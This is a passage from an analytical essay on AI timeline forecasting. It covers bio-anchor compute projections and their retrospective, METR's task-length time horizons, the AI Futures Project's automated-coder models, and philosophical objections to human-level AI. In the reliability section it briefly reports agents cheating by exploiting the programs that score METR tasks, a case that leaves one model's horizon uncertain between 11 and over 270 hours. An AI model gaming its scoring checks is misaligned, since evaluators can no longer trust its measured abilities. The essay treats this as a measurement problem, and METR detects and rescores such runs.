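By 2026 most forecasters who expected present methods to succeed had moved their dates to between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) examines why Cotra's median now looked late by comparing her growth rates, and those of a 2023 successor model, with Epoch AI's measurements. By Epoch AI's figures, each year physical training compute grew by a factor of 3.6 and methods became 3.0 times as efficient, so effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7. At that rate, growth of 12 orders of magnitude takes under 12 years, which gives 2032.

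Alexander writes in the retrospective that the earlier forecasters expected AI to get 3.6 times better a year in total. This looks like a slip, because he gives the same figure for Epoch AI's estimate of growth in physical compute alone. Cotra's own rates multiply to about 2.4, and the successor model's original settings give about 2.5 in the rerun discussed below. Growth of 3.6 times a year would also have covered 12 orders of magnitude in about 22 years, by 2042, a decade before her median.

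Alexander judges that Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, and that her forecast failed because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She had put it at about 30% a year, but it turned out to be about 200%. The simple formula shows how much each correction changes the forecast.

| Growth in physical compute | Growth from better methods | Combined | Years to cross 12 orders | Date |
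|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.86 (Cotra, after 2025) | 1.3 (Cotra) | 2.4 | 32 | 2052 |
| 1.86 | 3.0 (Epoch AI) | 5.6 | 16 | 2036 |
| 3.6 (Epoch AI) | 1.3 | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

On these figures, the error in physical compute matters almost as much as the error in methods. This is somewhat unfair to Cotra, because the 1.86 figure leaves out the jump in spending she expected by 2025. She was about right on the size of that jump. She expected a training cost of $1 billion, and the discussion under the rerun cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. She also left out the growth that came from developers running training for longer.

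The error in algorithmic progress came partly from Cotra's adjustment to the data and partly from the data itself. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her main source was a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained a series of image-recognition networks and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow benchmark than on a task as broad as human work. With the measured rate, the simple formula would have given about 2044. The rest of the error came from the choice of task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

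The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the weak spot early, warning almost in passing that the forecast for algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. His main complaint was that an elaborate model came down to an assumption that Moore's law would continue, and Alexander thinks he was wrong to single that out. But his broader point, that one or two poorly known parameters can determine the whole result, has held up well.

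Alexander's sensitivity test in 2022 had missed the problem because it left out the rate that turned out to be true. The fastest algorithmic progress he tried was a doubling every 18 months, whereas threefold growth a year is a doubling every seven or eight months. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, had criticised the model for using single fixed values for these rates instead of distributions. Wider distributions would have put more probability on early dates. The model gave a probability of under 10% to arrival by forecasters' current median date.

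Even the corrected figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* repeats the estimate that better techniques and data make models three times cheaper to develop each year. Critics think the method behind such estimates overstates progress because it counts cheaper ways to run existing models as gains in the ability of new, larger ones.

### Rerunning the successor model

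In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published the successor to Cotra's model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that places its own work in the same lineage, explains in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that Davidson kept Cotra's method for setting the training requirement. He added a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of the research that improves AI. His threshold was full economic automation, meaning AI that can do any task people did for pay in 2020, at a competitive price and after at most a year of adapting tools and workflows. The original settings gave a date around 2040, though Alexander gives 2043.

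John Crox reran this model with newer numbers and got about 2030. Epoch AI's growth rates explain only part of that change, though Alexander's account suggests they were enough to produce all of it. In Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), effective compute grows about 12-fold a year because the estimate for physical compute is a little higher, and the new rates alone move the date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from cutting the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000.

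Crox derived the lower requirement differently. He estimated that AI systems of late 2024, trained with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate around 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model puts six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, so Crox could calculate how much more compute full automation would require. He calls the 2.5% hard to ground in data and treats anything from 1% to 10% as reasonable. Lowering the requirement alone moves the date to 2032, and making both changes moves it to late 2028. His scenarios run from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

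So the rerun is good evidence of how fast AI is progressing, but provides very little evidence of how much further it must go to reach human level. It barely relies on the comparison with the brain anymore, and instead uses a guess about how much research AI can already automate. The AI Futures Project made a similar substitution. It now estimates the effective compute needed for its first milestone, an AI that can replace a company's programmers, from the length of the coding tasks models can complete.

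The corrected version of the model matches what forecasters now expect, which Alexander counts in its favour. But this agreement is not an independent test, because those forecasters use the same growth rates and some use descendants of the same model. Only the arrival of human-level AI at a known level of effective compute could show which anchor was approximately right. Everything measured since 2020 would look the same if the requirement were 10⁴¹.

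Alexander does think the evidence has ruled out one anchor, the shortest horizon, because systems can already do tasks that take people seconds or even hours and are still not human-level. This confuses two quantities. Cotra's horizon is how long a model must act in training before it gets useful feedback, which can differ from the length of the tasks the trained model can do. She told Filan that she would be most likely to change her mind if a model learned a long task with less compute than its apparent horizon implied. Language models that learned mostly by predicting the next word and can now do an hour's work look like evidence for shorter horizons, though the evidence is imperfect because developers now also train models on longer tasks.

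### Yudkowsky's objection

The most radical criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the method could not work with any growth rates. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which Alexander's review quotes at length, he argued that the amount of computation the brain does is no guide to how much an artificial mind will need. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People see that this inference is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how either turns computation into thought, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why combining ignorance about brains with ignorance about AI should produce knowledge.

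Yudkowsky compared Cotra's projection to Moravec's 1988 forecast that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. The hardware arrived roughly on time, but the AI did not. Cotra could answer that Moravec had left out the compute needed for training. But Yudkowsky argued that Moravec could not have known what his calculation was missing because he did not know how the machine would work, and that Cotra was in the same position.

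Averaging several estimates reduces error when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing. But Cotra's anchors are rival theories of what training has to accomplish, and if all of them are irrelevant, so is their average. Alexander says that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, leaving the most plausible one near the middle. This keeps the extreme anchors from shifting the median much, but it doesn't show that the middle anchor is right.

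Karnofsky replied that he would take the comparison with watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, and had started to match insects at about the power use of an insect's brain. He thinks computation does have this kind of record. That is a fair reason to expect more ability from more computation, but matching an insect falls far short of showing how much computation a model would need to match a person.

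Yudkowsky's second argument was about new methods. Cotra treated progress in methods as a yearly reduction in the computation needed for the same result. He calculated that her rate implied a gain of about 50 times since 2006. If so, a researcher using 2006 techniques could have matched the AI of 2021 with 50 times the computing power, which he thought plainly false.

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had advised Cotra, offered data from chess that support both sides. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than a thousand. By that measure, hardware contributed more than software. But no feasible amount of computation would bring the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015. Mark Xu suggested that this is because each method improves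 with computation only up to a limit, and a new method raises that limit. On this view, the discount is a useful summary as long as researchers keep finding the next method in time. Carl Shulman, another researcher, thinks they usually do, because abundant computing power lets them try more ideas.

Yudkowsky expected new methods to bring human-level AI sooner than Cotra projected. He declined to give a probability distribution, saying only that his behaviour suggested a median well before 2050. Forecasters have since moved their estimates earlier. Alexander credits Yudkowsky with expecting an earlier arrival but not with explaining it correctly, because Alexander thinks the existing approach advanced faster than Cotra had assumed.

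### The dispute over reasoning at run time

Critics of the retrospective think the mechanism did change. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, so a model can do better by using more computation for each answer. Cotra's model has no term for this effect. Alexander acknowledges a kink in the trend in late 2024 but considers it too small to matter on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude.

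Some evidence suggests that the kink was large. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judges that GPT-5 probably did not rest on a much better pretrained model (the product of the first and most general stage of training). If so, much of its improvement came from later stages of training and from reasoning at run time. Epoch AI (2026), reviewing the previous year, wrote that reasoning models had "propped up" the acceleration on leading benchmarks.

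Computation at run time costs money with every use. Past some point it's cheaper to hire a person, so run-time computation cannot replace many orders of magnitude of training computation. It may have been a large one-time gain.

A defender of the model can also count the episode as algorithmic progress, since better methods got more out of a given training run. That keeps the arithmetic intact, but if every new idea counts as algorithmic progress, no discovery can contradict the model, and nobody knows the rate of progress until afterwards. Crox largely left the reasoning methods out of his rerun, and thought they might raise algorithmic progress from a factor of three a year to ten or more. With physical compute growing 3.6 times a year, that would cut the time to gain each order of magnitude of effective compute from nearly a year to under eight months.

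## Projection from measured performance: task length and its doubling time

Projections from training compute are based on how much computation developers use to train a model, and they require a separate guess about how much would be enough for human-level work. A newer method, which has largely replaced comparisons with the brain, measures what finished models can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates each model by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. That length has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and forecasters extend the trend to project what future models will be able to do.

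### How METR measures task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In announcing the paper, METR (2025) explained that it chose task length because AI agents (models equipped with tools to act over many steps) seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

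METR sets out the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its results.

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as fast as they can. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. The geometric mean of their successful times is the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
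2. An agent attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. If t is the length of a task and h the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

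In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes one of the longer tasks, in which the agent has to write code that processes payments from different time zones and currencies without handling any payment twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and human experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The agent's chance of success is about even on average across two-hour tasks, but it varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours when METR first tested it. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

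### The series and its doubling time

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded values for most of the series. The last row comes from METR.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (confidence interval 5 to 66) |
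| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5's value is higher here than in its first test because METR has since changed its tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is a little more than threefold growth a year. A fit to models released since 2024, using the new tasks, gave a doubling time of 89 days. Later estimates are close to four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months. The table shows a similar acceleration, with the horizon doubling about every six months from GPT-4 to o1 and about every three and a half months from o1 to Claude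 Opus 4.6.

The forecaster's essay *METR Time Horizons* links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding it for success. Developers initially spent little on this training, so they could increase that spending much faster than their total spending on compute. They can no longer do so once it makes up a sizable share of the total, so the essay predicts that growth in task length will slow in 2026 or 2027.

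For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the growth in task length much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. METR sees no slowdown in the data that would support an S-curve, and notes that small changes in early data can move an S-curve's predicted ceiling enormously. As with Kurzweil's milestones, however, early data cannot rule out an S-curve.

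### From sixteen hours to a working year

The extrapolation takes one line:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present length)

A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings. The starting date for the table is March 2026.

| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 20 months (November 2027) |
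| 4 months | 14 months (May 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (March 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

As with the price of computing, an error in the starting value has a fairly small effect on the projected dates. If the true horizon in March 2026 was only eight hours, every date would be one doubling time later. A lasting return to the older growth rate would delay the date when the horizon reaches a working year by 21 months.

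These dates are for tasks like METR's, only longer. To turn them into dates for human-level AI, a forecaster has to assume that a system able to complete a well-specified, year-long task could also do what an employee does in a year. Employees have to find out what needs doing, persuade colleagues, change plans when the goal changes, and judge whether the result is any good. Even if the length of well-specified tasks that AI can complete kept doubling, that would not show that AI could do these things too.

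Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, written soon after the 2025 paper, objects that many readers took the trend as confirmation that AGI, meaning AI that can replace most workers or at least most remote workers, was less than five years away. The article argues that the paper contained little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. Task length has since begun growing roughly twice as fast, which weakens the evidence against those forecasts but doesn't change the article's main argument.

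### How reliable the numbers are

METR can locate a model's horizon only if its tasks include some that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026 the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few left that could set an upper bound. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore runs from 5 hours to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The ends of the interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

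METR called even its expanded set of tasks nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Choices in the analysis also affect the results more near the top of the range. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

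Cheating can matter far more. Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting the program that scores it, so METR's staff search the runs for such cases and score them again. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated a horizon of either 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. That range is too wide for the result to serve as the latest point from which to extend a trend.

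Critics have also questioned the human times. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation to test how much it could matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects short and long tasks alike shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

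ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible error that would change the slope of the trend. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to those for easier tasks. The measured time horizons of recent models would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than measured.

Marcus praises the care with which METR built its tasks but thinks the time a task takes a human is the wrong measure of its difficulty. METR answers that this time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that it holds over most of the range, but that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from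 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This correction makes recent progress look better. The step from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 took 21 months, and most of it falls in the easy stretch. The step from 40 minutes to 12 hours took 14 months and lies beyond that stretch. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as degrees of temperature do. If he is right, whether AI is "improving exponentially" depends partly on the choice of scale. A forecaster can still extend the trend in task length, but has to show separately that the relation between task length and useful ability stays the same.

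### Reliability and ordinary work

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs, and horizons at higher standards are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's first results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two values make b in the formula about 0.8. If the same curve held at the extremes, GPT-5 would have reached 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less.

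METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. It expects horizons at stricter standards to grow at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon has done so. If that is right, the horizon at a stricter standard reaches any given task length a fixed time after the 50% horizon does. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon, a gap of about two and a half doublings, or ten months if horizons double every four months.

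METR makes a similar reply about the kind of task. It accepts that its tasks are "cleaner" than paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin quotes other differences that METR listed: the tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few limits on resources, and few mistakes that do lasting damage. METR also says that its task times better reflect someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, than an experienced employee, who would be quicker. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. But they also found that time horizons grew exponentially at similar rates in other fields, starting from different levels. A field where the horizon is a hundred times shorter would lag by 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years at the four-month rate.

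That reply works only if the horizon grows as fast on messy work as on clean tasks. AI companies began to publish relevant data in late 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated the 80% horizon from records of how agents perform on real research tasks inside two companies. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

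Part of this gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. Naam notes METR's estimate that a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people METR hires, which could leave a factor of only three or four to explain. His more serious claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

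OpenAI's own figures are less discouraging at lower standards of success. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone completed 23% of tasks needing two to four hours of human work in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In both months, doubling the task length lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points. The rise of about 22 points over seven months therefore roughly equals two doublings of task length, or one every three and a half months, which matches METR's trend. This calculation is rough, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents in that time.

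Both findings could be true if agents fail many tasks for reasons unrelated to length. Such failures would keep the 80% horizon short even as success on long tasks improved. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work fits this explanation. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

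METR has tried another way to compare agents with people on open-ended work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person get the same improvement for the same money, with the agent doing better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, starting from a version volunteers had already made very fast. It estimated that each further 1% of speed costs people about $2,500, or 16 hours of work. With up to $10,000 per attempt, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

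In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its main measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes progress on the skills AI research needs as fast and increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says growth on some abilities is still exponential but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

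These results make the missing assumption more specific. Developers can easily reward a model for code that runs or a proof that checks, but rewarding a good choice of research question is harder because its value may take months to show. Human-level work includes both kinds of task. The trend in task length is good evidence about tasks that are easy to check, but so far there is no comparable record for tasks like choosing a research question.

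### From task length to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed attempt to turn task lengths into a date. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. One of the models behind it extended METR's trend to a "superhuman coder", and gave much of its weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the later ones together with it take

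T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon passes every finite length within 40 months, whether it starts at one second or one hour.

The blogger titotal, a physicist, made this the centre of a long critique in June 2025. He argued that the date depended largely on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all on the data, and that the curve fitted METR's earlier measurements badly. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended a curve that steepens. The argument is that an AI able to do any task a person can, however long, has no finite horizon, so its horizon must at some point outgrow every exponential. That is a reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually, but it does not show when or how sharply, and the date depends on both. The model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder,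 but Lifland had not relied on it alone, and his own median was 2030.

The project's next model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. At first the forecasters estimated the compute this would require from task lengths alone, but by mid-2026 they saw serious weaknesses in that method. They did not know which task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does, and they disagreed widely about how much the task-length curve would steepen.

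They therefore added two more ways to set the requirement, and now combine all three with weights. The one they trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extend the growth of uplift minus 1:

months needed = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put present uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Reaching 20 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028, counting from the summer of 2026. Raising the target to 32 would add less than four months. The date depends much more on present uplift, which is poorly known. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to the autumn of 2027. Kokotajlo's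 lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study whose results METR believes are too low, would push it back to 2030.

The third method uses revenue. The leading company's annual revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, and the forecasters guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. But he chose the thresholds himself, and the methods share one model of how fast effective compute grows, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored the answers they expected. The model gave a 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030, which Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, lowered to 60% to allow for what the model might have missed.

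The project's November 2026 update moved the dates earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes it in his newsletter thezvi, reports that all its authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which could take over all AI research, to arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that no one deliberately slows development. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030.

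The largest single reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, rather than a new time horizon. Rodriguez discusses this estimate in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some forecasters are overreacting and that much of the change reflects evidence they should have taken into account months earlier.

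## The objection that human-level AI awaits discoveries no one can schedule

Computing power per dollar, training compute and the length of tasks AI can complete all have measured trends, and a forecaster can extend any of them to a projected date for human-level AI. That date is meaningful only if continuing these trends is enough, and many critics think it isn't. If human-level AI needs an idea nobody has had yet, no one can measure how far away that idea is or how fast researchers are approaching it.

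### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

The best-known statement of this view is *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. They were responding to Kurzweil, who had put the singularity at 2045. They accepted that something like it might happen one day, but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

1. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a statement about past rates of progress. It isn't a physical law, and extrapolations of this sort work until they stop working.
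2. Faster hardware is not enough. Running today's software at higher speed would not produce a singularity, so someone has to write much more capable software.
3. Writing it requires a scientific understanding of human cognition, and researchers have barely begun to acquire one.
4. To acquire it in time for 2045, brain science would have to speed up enormously. But science advances irregularly. Major conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted", and now and then a new theory makes researchers reopen questions they had considered settled.
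5. Brain science is also likely to get harder as it goes. The deeper researchers look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

Better brain scans would not remove the need for discoveries about how the brain works. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes a comparison with a bird: a programmer who wants to simulate its flight needs more than a complete diagram of its anatomy, because the diagram does not show how the parts work together.

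The argument is strongest against Kurzweil's plan, which relied on reverse-engineering the brain. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, restates the argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) as a claim about three routes to the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves considered all three unlikely to succeed by 2045, but most of their evidence concerned the brain. AI Impacts concluded that they had given too little support for anyone to evaluate the claim. Saying that progress is slow and much work remains does not settle whether human-level AI will arrive by a given date. Critics who rule out 2045 need to estimate how much work remains and how fast it is proceeding, just as Kurzweil does.

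### Kurzweil's reply, and an earlier exchange

Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since he cited only the 2001 essay. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes Kurzweil's answers at length.

Kurzweil answered the charge that his law isn't physical by comparing it to the laws of thermodynamics, which also emerge from events no one can predict. The behaviour of a gas is predictable to high precision even though the position of each molecule is not. He argued that individual technology projects are likewise unpredictable, while overall price and capacity follow smooth paths.

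The comparison with gas molecules works only where many small contributions add up. If N independent events each add about the same amount, the random variation in their total is roughly 1/√N of the total. For 10²² gas molecules, that is one part in a hundred billion. For 10,000 small improvements in chip making, it is 1%. If human-level AI depends on four big ideas, the variation is 50%, and the average is of little use to a forecaster. The comparison is therefore a fair defence of projecting the price of computing, but it fails for the kind of progress Allen and Greaves had in mind.

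Kurzweil answered the complexity brake by repeating his argument from the size of the genome. If every neural structure were unique, as Allen had written, specifying the brain's design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome can hold. Kurzweil also wanted researchers to learn what the brain's modules do and borrow their methods, and he denied wanting to simulate a whole brain without understanding it.

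Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, made much the same objection five years before Allen and Greaves. In *Kurzweil's Argument for the Success of AI* (2006), he argued that Kurzweil's growth curves do not show that AI will succeed. Scanners collect more data and computers run faster each year, but neither trend measures how close anyone is to knowing how the brain thinks.

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who helped to popularise the term AGI, answered McDermott in the same journal in 2007. He conceded that Kurzweil had proved nothing, but thought it was wrong to demand proof of a claim about the future. He argued that human-level AI within decades was plausible enough to deserve serious research. He also thought researchers could build a general intelligence on principles quite unlike the brain's. Later developments have supported that second point more than Kurzweil's emphasis on brain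 scanning. But Goertzel conceded a lot, because showing that an outcome is plausible falls far short of projecting it.

### Aaronson's easier questions

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) made a version of the objection that doesn't depend on brain science. He compared human-level AI with P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. He did not work on P versus NP directly, because far easier questions had to be answered first and nobody could answer those yet. He thought human-level AI was in the same state.

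People who work on such problems, he wrote, learn to avoid saying how long a solution will take. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, but for most of the time those problems were open, even the greatest mathematicians could say nothing useful about when a proof would come.

Aaronson had worked in AI as a student and thought the field was making exciting progress. But he saw no support in the history of science for the idea that a field must either be failing or be on course to reach its ultimate goal within our lifetimes. Forced to guess, he expected human-level AI to take many more centuries or millennia, though he allowed for surprises.

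That guess goes well beyond the argument for it. Michael Vassar, commenting on the essay, said he could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia. Yudkowsky commented that Aaronson had mistaken his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away.

Aaronson has since said, in *On being wrong about AI* (2023), that he was wrong about the timing. He had told Yudkowsky in a 2009 podcast that superhuman AI might plausibly be thousands of years off, and he writes that he should have taken seriously the prospect of a civilisation-altering change within a decade or so. In partial defence, he writes that Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI, and no one did. The advance came from making neural networks larger, which neither man foresaw, and Aaronson still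 knows of no principle from which he should have predicted it.

He also says his mistake was to ask for evidence only from people who expected dramatic change, while in practice assuming that things would stay as they were. He still thinks he was right, in a sense, to say that no trend reliably led to human-level AI by any particular year.

Another weakness of the essay, more relevant to missing discoveries, is Aaronson's assumption that the easier questions "probably" had to be answered first. That is usually true in mathematics, where a proof needs its lemmas, but engineers can sometimes make progress without answering the theoretical questions. Deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) kept producing better systems even though, as Aaronson wrote in 2023, no one yet understood why it works, at least not well enough to predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

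### Whether human-level AI is impossible or intractable

Some critics go further and hold that the missing discovery will never come, because machines of the kind we build can't have human abilities at all. If they are right, the claim that human-level AI will arrive within a lifetime is false, and allowing more time would not make it true.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill does not consist of following rules. An experienced driver sees at once what matters on the road. A programmer who tries to write that skill down needs rules, then rules for when to apply those rules, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life. The main reply is that neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules. Dreyfus later accepted that part of his argument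 did not apply to such networks, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do.

Dreyfus had another argument, which still holds against careless extrapolation. He liked to quote his brother Stuart's remark that early claims of progress in AI were like saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. The monkey's height can rise steadily for some time, but you couldn't tell from a graph of that height that the climb must end at the top of the tree.

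Roger Penrose based his case on a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and a later book, he asked the reader to suppose that a mathematician's reasoning is a computer program. If the program is consistent, Gödel's method yields a true statement of arithmetic that the program cannot prove. Penrose argued that the mathematician can see that the statement is true, so the mathematician's reasoning is not that program.

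The usual reply is that Gödel's theorem shows only that the statement is true if the program is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To drop the "if", the mathematician would have to know that all of their own reasoning is consistent, and mathematicians make mistakes. Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024), adds that he has no idea how to measure performance on the task Penrose sets, which is just to see that the axioms of set theory are consistent. A machine can always claim to see it. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) mentions a flurry of news that year about AI proving dozens of esoteric theorems. This suggests that machines can do a good deal of mathematical work without whatever Penrose thinks they lack, though it doesn't refute him, because he was writing about understanding.

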